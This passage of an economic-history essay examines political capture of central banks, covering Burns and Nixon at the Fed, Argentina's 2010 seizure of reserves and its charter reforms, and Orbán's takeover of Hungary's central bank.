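Burns's colleagues had the same staff figures as he did and usually wanted less easing. At his first meeting as chairman, in February 1970, the staff offered a choice between holding the federal funds rate at just over 9 per cent and cutting it to between 7.5 and 8.5 per cent. Only one member spoke for the cut, but Burns announced a consensus close to it. Two members objected strenuously, and the proposal passed on a split vote. By early March the rate had fallen from 9.2 to 8.3 per cent. In March 1972 most members wanted to let the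 rate rise to 4.5 per cent or higher, and Burns talked them down to 4.25. Errors in the estimates of slack can't explain why Burns wanted more easing than his colleagues, because everyone was looking at the same estimates, but they may explain why his colleagues didn't fight harder.

The confidential inflation forecasts are a better test of whether Burns and his staff knew their policy was inflationary. Romer argues that if they had known, and had followed it for political reasons, the forecasts should have been about right on average. But during the Great Inflation the staff underpredicted inflation two quarters ahead by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and in Burns's early years the forecasts were often too low by 4 points or more.

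Weise cites a document that seems to show the opposite. In March 1973, the staff presented the FOMC with projections for the end of 1974 under three rates of money growth.

| Growth of M1 | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 5.5% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 6.2% |

The committee chose a range of 5 to 5.5 per cent, which meant accepting the existing inflation. Its members could see that slower money growth would bring inflation down and roughly how much unemployment this would cause. The staff estimated that lowering inflation by one point would require unemployment to be one point higher for about 6.4 quarters. They had not exaggerated, since Weise calculates that when the Fed did tighten in 1974, the figure was 8.3 quarters.

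That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people at the Fed thought monetary policy useless. But the same staff forecast inflation of 4 per cent for the second quarter of 1973, which was about to begin, and it turned out to be 6.8. They understood the direction of monetary policy's effects but badly misjudged the state of the economy. The document therefore supports Weise over Romer on what the Fed believed, and it supports Orphanides on the Fed's measurement errors.

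The timing of Fed policy after Nixon's re-election is nearly the opposite of what coercion alone would produce. From February to July 1974, while Nixon was still president, the Fed raised the federal funds rate from 9 to almost 13 per cent. In October, two months after he resigned, it began to ease, even though its staff were still forecasting inflation of 8 per cent. By March 1975 its target was between 4.75 and 5.75 per cent. Weise finds that the FOMC monitored its political support throughout. In the spring of 1974 Burns told members that the administration had made inflation its priority and that no congressman had written to complain about the latest rise in rates. By October some members were warning that a recession would turn the public against the Fed.

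Thomas Lubik, Christian Matthes and Tim Sablik later defended Burns's record by pointing to this tightening. Their defence has some merit. Inflation fell from 12.5 per cent in the last quarter of 1974 to 6.2 per cent in the second quarter of 1975, and Burns argued in September 1974 against a quick recovery. He would not have done that if he had never wanted to fight inflation. But he did not bring inflation fully under control, and it was above 10 per cent by the spring of 1979, a year after he left.

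Burns's conduct in 1977 is the hardest to explain by his beliefs. By then his public statements had become more conventional, and Romer's method gives an implied natural rate of unemployment of 8.2 per cent for his last years, though this figure deserves some caution because Weise finds FOMC members naming 5.5 to 6. The staff's inflation forecasts had improved too. Yet Burns kept money easy, which Romer calls puzzling. Weise offers an explanation by quoting Burns, who told the FOMC in January 1977, just as Jimmy Carter took office, that cutting its targets for money growth would look like an attempt to frustrate a newly elected president and Congress. Burns offered changes that several members called cosmetic. His term was due to end a year later and, according to Weise, he badly wanted Carter to reappoint him. Carter chose G. William Miller instead.

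The best comparison is with Paul Volcker, who became chairman in August 1979 and raised interest rates until inflation came down. Like Burns, he talked about wage bargaining and costs, and he said in 1980 that relying on monetary policy alone would be a heavy burden. As president of the New York Reserve Bank in April 1977, he had gone along with one of Burns's minimal steps, adding that he would have wanted more "if we were living really in an apolitical climate". By 1979 Carter and the leaders of Congress had named inflation as the country's chief enemy, and before the big tightening that October Volcker told the FOMC that the administration was ready for a strong programme. He kept going after unemployment had passed 8 per cent in the recession of 1981. Weise concludes that the politics had changed more than the economics.

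Burns and Volcker are hard to compare because the Fed's view of the economy had also changed, with Romer's implied natural rate of unemployment rising from 4.6 per cent under Miller to 8 per cent under Volcker. Volcker may also have been braver than Burns.

### What FOMC members gave as their reasons

In *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2026, first released in December 2025), Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues counted policymakers' views instead of selecting telling quotations. They used the FOMC's records for 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990, which gave them 4,772 observations of one person at one meeting. At least two trained assistants read each record, a third settled their disagreements, and the economists made the final classification. They noted each person's preferred interest rate, the reasons given and any outside pressure mentioned. When a member discussed the effects of monetary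 policy, they also scored from 1 to 5 whether that member expected a policy change to affect mostly output or mostly prices.

The evidence from Fed meetings favours belief over coercion. Every member received the same staff forecasts, so these could not account for the disagreements within a meeting. Members' beliefs about the effects of monetary policy explained much more. Those who expected it to act mainly on prices tended to cite inflation as their reason for changing rates, while those who expected it to act on output cited jobs and growth. Howes and colleagues trace these differences partly to different estimates of the natural rate, which gives Orphanides some support. When unemployment was high, members thought that easier money would raise output more and prices less, which fits the Fed's outlook in 1971.

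Their test found little evidence that political pressure influenced policy. They found only 215 mentions of outside pressure in 25 years, and members who mentioned pressure from the president or Congress did not want significantly different interest rates from those who didn't. Congress was mentioned 80 times and the president and his officials 65 times, although Weise thinks the Fed deferred less to Congress than to the president.

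This method would probably miss what happened to Burns, though. Nixon made his demands by telephone and in the Oval Office, and never repeated them openly to the committee. Howes and colleagues assume that members had no reason to hide pressure because they expected the records to stay secret. But according to Romer and Romer, members between 1964 and 1976 expected the Fed to publish the records after about five years. A chairman who has decided to give way can also offer his colleagues an economic argument for doing so, and a reader of the record would then have to attribute his decision to belief. So the study explains a good deal about why FOMC members disagreed with one another, but not much about why Burns changed his mind in the autumn of 1971.

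### Choosing a chairman who already agrees

Howes and colleagues also measured how much each member's preference affected the committee's decision. When the chairman wanted the federal funds rate to move by a point, the committee moved it by more than 0.8 of a point. The other governors had about half as much influence, and members who dissented lost about a third of theirs over the next four meetings. The chairman's measured influence may be partly due to chairmen asking only for what they could get, but earlier work by Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea also found that the chairman has disproportionate influence. A president who picks the right chairman therefore has little need to persuade the other members.

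Coercion and belief are hard to separate here because Nixon chose a chairman who already leaned toward the policy he wanted. Burns had urged easier credit on him before the 1960 election and thought that a recession was the worst way to fight inflation. The change of chairman affected policy within weeks. At William McChesney Martin's last meeting, in January 1970, the FOMC held its tight policy although the economy was already in recession and Nixon's officials had spent a year asking for a gentler approach. Four weeks later the staff's forecasts were only slightly worse, but Burns pushed through a cut that almost none of his colleagues had argued for. Weise thinks that if Nixon had not replaced Martin, the Fed might have beaten inflation then. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that politics would not have allowed it, since Martin faced the same president and Congress, though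 he had less to lose because he was about to retire.

Both explanations are probably true. Nixon did not need much coercion to get the easing of 1970, because Burns already wanted it. He needed it in 1971, when Burns thought the Fed had done enough. The tapes therefore record only the disagreement that remained after Nixon had chosen Burns as chairman. A president who chose a chairman who agreed with him more would have fewer angry conversations and might get his way more often, so counting those conversations would understate his influence.

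Choosing a like-minded chairman is also much easier to defend than pressing one in private. The Senate votes on the president's nominee, and voters who want lower unemployment are entitled to a president who looks for a chairman to deliver it. But the senators who confirmed Burns in December 1969 did not know that Nixon had privately asked him that October to keep the country out of a recession.

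## How did Argentina's government get hold of its central bank's reserves in 2010?

In December 2009 Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, Argentina's president from 2007 to 2015, ordered the central bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its dollar reserves. The governor refused, so she dismissed him, and she had the money by 1 March 2010 even though a judge had blocked the order. Nixon had wanted Burns to change interest rates rather than hand over reserves, and unlike Nixon, she acted openly, by published decree.

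### Why the government wanted the dollars

A central bank's foreign reserves are its gold and foreign assets, mostly safe bonds and deposits in dollars. The bank can sell them to support the national currency when people rush to sell it. A government can tax its citizens in pesos, but it can't print dollars, so a government that owes dollars and can't borrow them cheaply will be tempted to use the reserves.

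Argentina had defaulted on its debts in 2001. In 2005 it restructured 76 per cent of what it owed private creditors, and many of the remaining creditors, known as holdouts, were suing. About $13 billion of international debt fell due in 2010, and RNZ, citing the BBC, put that year's budget gap at $2 billion to $7 billion.

The law let the government use only part of the reserves. According to Marval's *Use of the Central Bank reserves in Argentina* (2010), a law firm's guide to the dispute, reserves had to cover the whole monetary base, which is the cash in circulation plus the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. In December 2005 President Néstor Kirchner, Fernández's husband, declared any reserves above that level "freely available". The government could use them to repay international lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as long as the payment had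 a neutral monetary effect. Congress ratified the change, and in January 2006 Argentina repaid the IMF $9.53 billion.

The test for excess reserves was lenient. It compared reserves only with the monetary base and left out the notes that the central bank had sold to take pesos out of circulation, which the bank would also have to repay.

### The Bicentennial Fund

On 14 December 2009 Fernández signed an emergency decree creating the Bicentennial Fund. The bank was to transfer $6.569 billion, with $2.187 billion going to international lenders and $4.382 billion to private bondholders. To make this legal, the decree extended the 2005 rule to the government's debts in general and dropped the condition about monetary effects. In return the bank would get a ten-year Treasury note that it could not sell. The note would pay whatever the reserves earned, capped at one percentage point below LIBOR,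 the rate at which big banks lent to each other.

Boletín Oficial's *Decreto Nº 2010/2009* (2009) contains the government's case. Reserves had grown from $8.2 billion in early 2003 to $47.5 billion, and they now earned less than 0.5 per cent a year. The government argued that holding so many safe foreign assets meant lending Argentine savings to rich countries, and had not enabled Argentina to borrow cheaply. Fernández, quoted in AP's *Judge blocks bid to fire Argentine bank chief*, said it was better to use reserves earning 0.5 or 1 per cent than to borrow at 14 or 15. On $6.569 billion, the difference between 0.5 and 14 per cent is almost $900 million a year.

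That is a serious argument, but some of the saving came at the bank's expense. Investors wanted 14 per cent because they doubted that Argentina would pay, and the bank would now carry the same risk for almost no interest. The Treasury could also spend the pesos it would otherwise have needed to buy the dollars.

Martín Redrado, the bank's governor since 2004, had overseen the IMF payment but refused to make this one until Congress approved it. The bank's charter made preserving the value of the currency its main purpose and protected it from orders by the president. The constitution gave Congress the power to arrange payment of the national debt. Congress had approved the 2006 payment before the money moved, and that payment had gone to an international lender. Redrado also feared that the holdouts would seize the reserves.

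### Dismissal by decree

The government asked Redrado to resign on 6 January 2010, and the next day Fernández and her ministers dismissed him by decree for misconduct and neglect of duty. The charter required her to hear the advice of a congressional committee first. In the decree, quoted by El Litoral (2010), the ministers argued that Congress was in summer recess, that the committee did not yet exist and that its advice would not have bound the president anyway. They therefore exempted the dismissal from this requirement.

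On 8 January a federal judge, María José Sarmiento, suspended both decrees. She ruled that the president could remove the governor only after a recommendation from lawmakers. She also found no emergency to justify bypassing Congress over the reserves, because repaying the debt would affect the economy only in the medium and long term. Redrado went back to work that day.

Miguel Pesce, whom the government had named interim governor, defended the order in MercoPress' *Mrs. Kirchner gets her way and will pay debts with Central Bank* (2010), arguing that even an independent bank had to obey the constitution, and therefore the decree. His argument had some legal force, since an emergency decree in Argentina stays in effect unless both houses of Congress reject it. But Pesce assumed that there was an emergency, a claim Sarmiento had rejected.

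Redrado's return was brief. According to Euromoney's *The end of the Redrado era* (2010), the government warned him on 22 January not to re-enter the bank, and police stopped him at the door two days later. He testified to the congressional committee on 28 January and resigned the next day. "I went through all the institutional steps," he told reporters, according to China Daily's *Argentina's Central Bank president resigns* (2010).

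On 3 February the committee backed the governor's dismissal, and Fernández confirmed it even though he had already resigned. The same day she named Mercedes Marcó del Pont, the head of a state-owned bank, to replace him. Marcó del Pont told reporters that she believed in the central bank's operational autonomy but did not think it could be independent of the country's economic policies.

### The same money by another route

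The court order remained in force under the new governor, Marcó del Pont, and an appeals court upheld it on 24 February. She said the bank would instead pay the Treasury its 2009 profits, which, according to MercoPress (2010), were almost as large as the Bicentennial Fund.

On 1 March, in her speech opening the new session of Congress, Fernández announced three decrees. The first repealed the December decree. The second took $2.187 billion to pay international lenders, which the 2005 rule already allowed. The third, another emergency decree, took $4.382 billion to pay private bondholders through a new fund. The bank moved the money that day, a spokesman confirmed (*Argentina taps $6.5 billion in reserves to pay debt*, The Himalayan Times, 2010).

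Marval points out that, after the split, nobody could hold up the payments to international lenders by challenging the payments to bondholders. The split also undermined the lawsuits. Another judge, Claudia Rodríguez Vidal, immediately froze the new fund, but on 30 March the appeals court released it because the original case had been about the December decree, which no longer existed. The court did not decide whether the president had the right to take the money.

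In the decrees (Boletín Oficial, 2010), the government accused opposition legislators of taking a political question to court instead of debating it in Congress. The accusation is less persuasive because Fernández had not put the question to Congress herself, where the opposition had a majority. On the day Congress returned, she again claimed that there was no time for an ordinary law.

The government also published a table meant to show that the lawsuits had done harm. Argentina's country risk, the extra interest that investors demand to hold its bonds, fell from 1,062 basis points in June 2009 to 660 at the end of the year, then rose to 826 by late February. But the table starts more than five months before the decree, when markets everywhere were recovering from the financial crisis. The later rise coincided with the debt troubles of Greece and its neighbours, which the government mentioned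 in the later decree that contained the table.

In April the lower house rejected the new decrees, and a day later the Senate confirmed Marcó del Pont by 35 votes to 34. One house could not cancel an emergency decree by itself, so the fund survived. Central Banking's headline, *Argentina’s Marcó del Pont gets green light but reserves plan fails*, was premature. Marval puts the fund's size for 2012 at almost $5.7 billion.

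### The creditors in New York

Redrado's fear about the holdouts had a basis in law. American courts normally protect a foreign central bank's property from its government's creditors. The holdouts argued that Argentina's bank was the government's "alter ego", in effect an arm of the state, and that they could therefore seize its property to collect the government's debts. They had been trying since Kirchner's decrees of December 2005, when two investment funds, EM and NML Capital, went after about $105 million that the bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If the bank obeyed a presidential order that Congress had not approved, the holdouts would have new evidence for their argument.

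In April 2010, five weeks after the bank moved the money, Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ruled that the bank was the government's alter ego. An appeals court overturned the ruling in July 2011 because American law protects money a central bank holds for itself, whether or not the bank is independent. The two funds also tried to make the bank liable for all of the government's debts to them. The same court rejected this in August 2015, reasoning that influence over a central bank's policy was not control of its daily business.

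So Redrado correctly predicted what the creditors would argue, although they eventually lost. The rulings do not show that the bank was independent in the economists' sense, because a court can treat a central bank as a separate body even after the government has replaced its governor and spent its reserves.

### The 2012 charter

Fernández won re-election in October 2011, and on 22 March 2012 Congress passed a law rewriting the bank's charter. The main changes, set out in Boletín Oficial's *Ley 26.739* (2012), were these:

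| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preserve the value of the currency | Promote monetary and financial stability, jobs, and development with social equity, within the government's policies |
| Loans to the Treasury | Up to 12% of the monetary base plus 10% of a year's government revenue | The same, plus another 10% of revenue in exceptional circumstances, for up to 18 months |
| Reserves the bank must keep | Enough to cover the monetary base | Whatever its board thinks exchange-rate policy needs |

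The third change probably mattered most for the reserves. It let a board chosen by the president decide how much of the reserves was "excess", an amount that had previously simply been calculated. Yet the law kept the clause protecting the bank from the executive's orders, so anyone who checked only that clause would have seen no loss of independence.

Opinions of the reform differed sharply. MercoPress (2012) described the bank as the president's "piggy bank" and reported that a plaque bearing the old mission had been removed from its lobby. Truthout's *The Shots Heard Round the World* welcomed a bank that would do more than fight inflation, for example by steering subsidised credit towards jobs and fairer development. The reform has a much better claim to be democratic direction than the 2010 decrees, because a newly re-elected government proposed it, Congress voted for it in public, and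 it applied to later governments too. But it also legalised much of what Fernández had already done without Congress's consent.

### What the Treasury took, and what happened to prices

The fullest list of these transfers comes from a hostile source, the message that President Javier Milei sent to Congress with a reform bill in July 2026. That message, *Reforma de la Carta Orgánica del Banco Central de la República Argentina* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), lists more than a dozen decrees and other measures, from 2005 to 2023, by which the Treasury obtained the bank's dollars. In exchange, the bank received notes that it could not sell and that paid little or no interest. By April 2025 it held notes with a face value of $69.4 billion, more than ten times the sum that Redrado had refused to hand over.

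The notes also helped the Treasury get pesos. Suppose the bank holds a note for $1 billion when a dollar costs 4 pesos, so it values the note at 4 billion pesos. If the peso falls to 8 per dollar, the note's value rises to 8 billion pesos, and the bank records a profit of 4 billion. Nobody has paid the bank anything, but it can create 4 billion pesos and pass them to the Treasury as profit. The more the peso fell, the more the bank could hand over, which was a form of fiscal dominance.

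Reserves were about $47 billion when the charter changed. They had fallen to about $25 billion when Fernández left office in December 2015, and to about $21 billion when Milei took over in December 2023. Debt payments were only one cause, since the bank also sold dollars to support the peso. Prices rose by about 211 per cent in 2023. The notes can't be blamed for all of this. Milei's list contains no measures from Mauricio Macri's presidency (December 2015 to December 2019), but inflation still reached about 54 per cent in 2019.

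### The false inflation figures

Argentina's official inflation figures were unreliable for much of this period. Early in 2007, Néstor Kirchner's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the statistics office. For the next seven years the official inflation rate was usually around 10 per cent or less, while independent estimates were often 20 to 25 per cent. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own figures, so opposition members of Congress began publishing an average of the private estimates. The IMF censured Argentina over its statistics in February 2013, and INDEC introduced a new index a year later.

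The false figures saved the government money, because it had issued peso bonds whose value rose with the official index. If prices rose by 22 per cent and the index by only 10, an investor who had lent 100 pesos was owed 110 but needed 122 to buy the same goods, a loss of almost a tenth in real terms in one year. The false figures also hid from voters how much easy money was raising prices, and may have given investors less warning.

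False inflation figures make it hard to hold a central bank to account for preserving the value of money. Argentina's official figures even made Redrado, the governor whom Fernández dismissed, look more successful. When he resigned, he claimed to have brought the country its first monetary stability in 30 years. That was plausible based on data from INDEC, the national statistics agency, but independent estimates suggested that inflation was about twice the official rate. Legislators protesting against his removal in the Cámara de Diputados de Buenos Aires, the lower house of the largest province, put INDEC first in their list of institutions the government had already trampled on.

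### The bank under Milei

Milei campaigned on closing the central bank but has instead tried to make it independent. His government wrote in the July 2026 message that the bank had given the Treasury no new loans under the charter's lending article since he took office. In April 2025 the IMF approved a $20 billion loan programme for Argentina. The next month, under an agreement with the IMF, the Treasury paid the bank $12 billion for some of the notes (Simauchi, 2025, *Argentina Government Paid Down $12 Billion Debt to Central Bank*). Prices rose by about 118 per cent in 2024, far more slowly than the year before.

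On 26 November 2026 Congress passed his reform of the charter. La Prensa's *Diputados convirtió en ley la reforma de la Carta Orgánica* (2026) lists the main changes. The bank's only mandate is again to preserve the value of the currency, and it may not finance the government directly or indirectly. To remove a director, a president must show a cause from a fixed list and win the votes of 37 senators, a majority of the whole Senate. In its July message, the government explained that disagreement over monetary policy would not count as a cause, but the bill did not say so.

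This rule might have saved Redrado, since Fernández could find only 35 votes for his successor. Milei had proposed a stronger rule, requiring two thirds of the members present in both houses. The Senate lowered the threshold, and the government tried to restore its own text in the lower house. The final vote was 141 to none, with 99 abstentions. According to El Día's *Reforma del Banco Central* (2026), the opposition abstained so that the Senate's version would stand. A future president could still try to exempt a dismissal from the rule by emergency decree, as Fernández tried to do in January 2010, and Congress or the courts would then have to stop it.

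The law may not outlast Milei's presidency. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay passed similar reforms with support from several parties, according to Il Foglio's *Milei reforms the Central Bank* (2026), but the Peronists, the movement both Kirchners belonged to, have promised to repeal Argentina's if they return to power.

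## How did Hungary's government take over its central bank by law and appointment?

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and from 2010 to 2026, filled the post of central bank governor four times, once by reappointing the sitting governor, and never dismissed one. He always chose one of his own finance or economy ministers, past or present. Fernández needed emergency decrees because the opposition controlled Argentina's Congress, but Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution.

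The governor at that point was András Simor, who took office under a Socialist government in 2007 for a six-year term ending in March 2013. His bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), set Hungary's policy rate, called the base rate, because the country was in the European Union (EU) but did not use the euro. EU treaties protected the bank's independence, and the government had to consult the European Central Bank (ECB) before changing the bank's law.

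### The governor's pay and the outsiders' votes

In July 2010 the government proposed cutting Simor's pay by 75 per cent, to 2 million forints (about €7,100) a month. The ECB objected that a government may not change the terms on which central bankers took their jobs, according to XpatLoop's *ECB Warns Hungarian Gov’t Against Cutting MNB Salaries* (2010). The principle is sensible, since a government that can cut a governor's pay can punish the governor for decisions on interest rates.

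The government replied that the pay cap covered the whole public sector. XpatLoop's *Hungarian Cabinet Rejects ECB Warning Over MNB Pay Cuts* (2010) quotes the prime minister's spokesman listing the Supreme Court, the Constitutional Court and the State Audit Office among the other institutions affected. A general, public cap imposed when the budget was tight looks more like democratic direction than capture. But it also affected a governor whom Orbán was attacking personally, as the lawyer István Gárdos (2012) points out.

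The next change mattered more because it let Fidesz fill a majority of the MNB's Monetary Council, which sets the base rate, two years before Simor's term ended. The council's seven members were the governor, two deputies and four outsiders. The governor and the prime minister had each nominated two of the outsiders. In December 2010 parliament gave one of its own committees the right to choose all four, as Central Banking's *Central Bank of Hungary (MNB)* records. The four seats came free the following spring.

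The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, hinted that the European Commission, which enforces EU law, might sue. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by D&T correctly expected the government to go ahead anyway, and thought the new members would probably keep their seats even if Hungary lost in court.

There was a case for the new rule, because a governor who picks some of the council's outside members is choosing people who are meant to check him. Orbán was also not the first to try this. In 2005 the Socialist prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány obtained the right to add four members to the council, according to Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi* (2005).

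### The law of 2011

Hungary's new central bank law took effect on 1 January 2012. It opened by forbidding the government to influence the bank, but later articles required the bank to send the agenda of its Monetary Council to the government and to let a minister attend the council's meetings without a vote. The law also allowed a third deputy governor, nominated by the prime minister, and two more council seats (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012, English translation).

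On 30 December 2011, parliament passed a separate constitutional law authorising a merger of the central bank with the financial regulator. A new president would have run the merged body with Simor as a vice-president, demoting him without formally dismissing him. The ECB (2011) warned that this would breach the EU rule on removing governors, and that the larger council could be used to influence decisions. It also complained of three major revisions of the bank's law in 18 months. Gárdos counted ten amendments in two years, most of them about the bank's leaders, their appointment and their pay.

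Hungary could not easily ignore these objections, because it had just asked the IMF and the EU for a loan. Their negotiators broke off talks in December over the bill. Orbán gave up the merger around 20 January, according to Vindobona's *Central Bank Act* (2012). On 17 January the Commission had opened an infringement case, which can end with the EU's Court of Justice fining a member state, and had given Hungary a month to reply. In March it asked for more evidence on the central bank, according to the European Commission's *Hungary* (2012).

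The Ministry for National Economy explained in *The government is committed to resolve all issues raised* that Hungary gave way because it wanted to start loan talks, which required settling the case. Parliament passed the amendments on 6 July 2012. That same day, in *Statement by Ms. Ivaschenko*, the IMF's representative in Budapest, Iryna Ivaschenko (2012), announced a visit to negotiate the loan. The European Commission (2012) closed its case on 19 July.

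The amended text, also translated by the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2012), shows what Hungary withdrew.

| Rule in January 2012 | After July 2012 |
|---|---|
| The government gets the council's agenda and a minister attends | Withdrawn |
| Dismissal for failing to meet the conditions of the job or a severe breach of duty | Only on the EU's grounds, and a court must confirm them if the official appeals |
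| The bank merges with the regulator under a new president | Withdrawn |
| The council decides deputies' duties and how the bank communicates | Withdrawn |
| Up to three deputy governors (previously two) | Kept |
| Up to nine council seats (previously seven) | Kept, and outsiders must outnumber the governor and deputies |
| Governor's pay of ten times average earnings | Kept |

The rule about outsiders was a weak safeguard because parliament elected them. If the bank had three deputies, the council needed exactly five outsiders to stay within nine seats. The governing party would choose those five, and the prime minister would nominate people to the other four seats as terms ended. In its *Summary of the opinion of the MNB*, Magyar Nemzeti Bank also objected to the pay rule because it cut the salaries of people already in office.

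The Commission removed the government's seat at the central bank's meetings and its easiest way of getting rid of Simor, but it left the government in control of appointments, which gave it more influence over the bank with each vacancy.

### Waiting for Simor to leave

The outsiders could set rates before Simor left. In January 2012 the council held the base rate at 7 per cent when markets expected a rise, and Gárdos reports that the outsiders were widely assumed to have resisted one. From August they outvoted Simor and his deputies month after month. By February 2013 the council had cut the rate seven times, by 25 basis points each time, to 5.25 per cent.

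Their case was better than it looked. Inflation was well above the bank's 3 per cent target, but the economy was in recession, and in its July statement the council attributed much of the inflation to tax changes and other official measures (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012). Such measures raise prices once, and their effect drops out of the annual inflation rate after a year. Inflation fell sharply in 2013.

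When Simor's term ended in March 2013, Orbán appointed György Matolcsy, his economy minister since 2010, to succeed him. Matolcsy's ministry had drafted the concessions to the Commission a year earlier. One of Simor's deputies, Júlia Király, resigned in protest that spring. By October Orbán or Fidesz had picked the whole council, according to *ECB raps Hungary* (2013). Hungary never took the IMF loan. It could borrow from investors again, so it no longer faced the outside pressure that had led to the amendments.

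The government also revived the merger, and on 1 October 2013 the MNB absorbed the financial regulator, putting Matolcsy in charge of both. Mihály Varga, the new economy minister, argued that an earlier merger might have prevented the reckless foreign-currency lending of previous years (XpatLoop's *Xpat Opinion*, 2013). The ECB welcomed the idea, saying that a small financial market had good reasons to put these powers in one body, according to Budapest Business Journal's *ECB*. It later complained about the rushed consultation and the lack of money for the new tasks. In 2011 it had objected to placing someone above the governor, which the government no longer needed to do with Matolcsy as governor.

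### What Matolcsy's bank did

Matolcsy kept cutting. The base rate reached 2.1 per cent in July 2014 and 0.9 per cent in May 2016.

In June 2013 the MNB also started the Funding for Growth Scheme, which resembled a programme the Bank of England had launched the year before. The MNB lent to commercial banks at zero interest, and the banks lent the money to small and medium-sized firms at no more than 2.5 per cent. By 2017 roughly 40,000 firms had borrowed about 2,800 billion forints. The law required the MNB to support the government's economic policy as long as this did not endanger price stability, so the scheme fitted its mandate while inflation was low.

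The cheap loans became costly to the MNB later. Money that a central bank creates to make such loans ends up in the accounts that commercial banks hold with it, and it pays interest on those accounts at about its policy rate. A zero-interest loan of 100 forints therefore costs it 1 forint a year when that rate is 1 per cent and 13 forints when it is 13 per cent. The MNB lost more than 1,700 billion forints in 2023, and the cheap loans were one of several reasons.

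The government can also claim success with mortgages. Before 2008 many Hungarians had borrowed in Swiss francs because the interest was lower, and their debts grew when the forint fell. In November 2014 the government and the banks agreed to convert these loans into forints. The banks needed about €9 billion for the conversion, and buying it on the open market would have pushed the forint down, so the MNB sold it to them from its reserves. Two months later the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc, which jumped, but most Hungarian borrowers no longer owed francs.

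### Low inflation, and then the highest in the EU

The government defends the takeover by arguing that inflation stayed low for years afterwards while growth recovered. Official figures support this, but inflation was also low in the euro area.

| Year | Inflation, Hungary | Inflation, euro area | Base rate, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 2015 | −0.1% | 0.2% | 1.35% |
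| 2017 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 14.5% | 8.4% | 13.0% |
| 2023 | 17.6% | 5.4% | 10.75% |
| 2024 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 6.5% |

Until about 2016 Hungarian inflation mostly followed the euro area's, and falling oil prices and government orders to cut household energy bills helped hold it down. Matolcsy deserves some credit for seeing that these conditions allowed large rate cuts. The economy grew by about 4 per cent in 2014 after shrinking in 2012, but large EU development funds also contributed. By 2019 inflation was two percentage points above the euro area's, and the base rate was 2.5 percentage points below inflation.

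Prices surged after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hungarian inflation peaked at 25.7 per cent in January 2023, while the euro area's peak was 10.6 per cent. Czechia and Poland are fairer comparisons because the euro area includes richer countries, and inflation peaked at around 18 per cent in both. This suggests that most of Hungary's surge came from outside the country, but perhaps seven points of the peak had domestic causes.

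A captured bank cannot be blamed for all seven. The MNB started raising rates in June 2021, a year before the ECB. The government paid large tax refunds to families and extra pensions shortly before the April 2022 election, much as Nordhaus's theory would predict. In October 2022 the bank offered 18 per cent on overnight deposits to defend the forint. Matolcsy publicly blamed the government's price caps for making inflation worse, and ministers complained that rates were too high. Orbán had chosen a like-minded governor, but by then Matolcsy was resisting him, and the law made Matolcsy hard to remove.

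### The foundations

Starting in 2013, the MNB set up foundations, mostly named after Pallas Athene, to promote economics teaching and research. It gave them hundreds of billions of forints (hundreds of millions of dollars) from profits it could otherwise have kept as reserves or paid to the Treasury. The foundations put part of the money into government bonds, and the ECB warned that this might conflict with the EU's ban on central banks financing governments.

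In 2016 parliament passed a law to let the central bank's foundations keep their spending secret. A Fidesz politician argued that the money was no longer public money once the bank had given it away. The Constitutional Court struck the law down, and the foundations had to publish their contracts.

The State Audit Office reported on the MNB's foundations in March 2025, weeks after Matolcsy's second term ended. The auditors found that the main foundation's fund manager had made risky investments, largely in property, that put several hundred billion forints in doubt, and that the MNB had supervised it badly. They filed a criminal complaint. Their finding is more credible because the office's head, László Windisch, had been one of Matolcsy's deputy governors.

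The central bank's independence made it awkward to criticize its foundations, but the government still had ways to scrutinize them. Parliament replaced the 2011 law when the regulator joined the bank in 2013, but the new law kept the same rules on oversight. A finance minister represented the state as the bank's owner, and a six-member supervisory board oversaw everything except monetary policy and the bank's other core tasks. The governing parties nominated the board's chairman, and the minister chose two of its members. If the minister and the board missed the foundations' losses, the law was not the main reason.

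### After Orbán

Varga, who had succeeded Matolcsy as economy minister, also succeeded him as central bank governor in March 2025. At his hearing the previous December, he had promised to protect the bank's independence and its 3 per cent inflation target, after ministers had called for looser policy for months (D&T's *Hungary's Next Central Bank Chief Commits to Independence*, 2024). He kept the base rate at 6.5 per cent through his first year. In August 2026 the council cut it to 5.5 per cent as inflation fell faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to Népszava's *Euróra várva* (2026).

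In April 2026 Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar, whose government has made addressing corruption under Orbán a priority. In July it created an office to recover public assets, with powers to investigate and prosecute. In September a criminal complaint followed the central bank's own audit, which found that the bank had bought property at inflated prices under Matolcsy.

Police arrested Matolcsy on 21 October. His lawyer said they suspected him of economic fraud causing significant damage and of using a forged document (Fortune's *Hungary arrests former central bank chief and longtime Orbán ally*, 2026). Hungary issued an international warrant for his son Ádám the same day (Money.pl's *Węgry rozliczają układ Orbana. Syn byłego prezesa Narodowego Banku poszukiwany*, 2026). On 19 November prosecutors asked a court to keep Matolcsy in pretrial detention for three more months (Budapest Business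 Journal's *Prosecutors Seek 3-Month Extension of Former MNB Governor György Matolcsy’s Detention*, 2026). The case concerns a deal that handed a foundation's fund manager to his son's associates, according to YAC News' *Orbán's former central bank chief György Matolcsy held in massive corruption probe* (2026). Matolcsy denies wrongdoing, and no court has convicted him.

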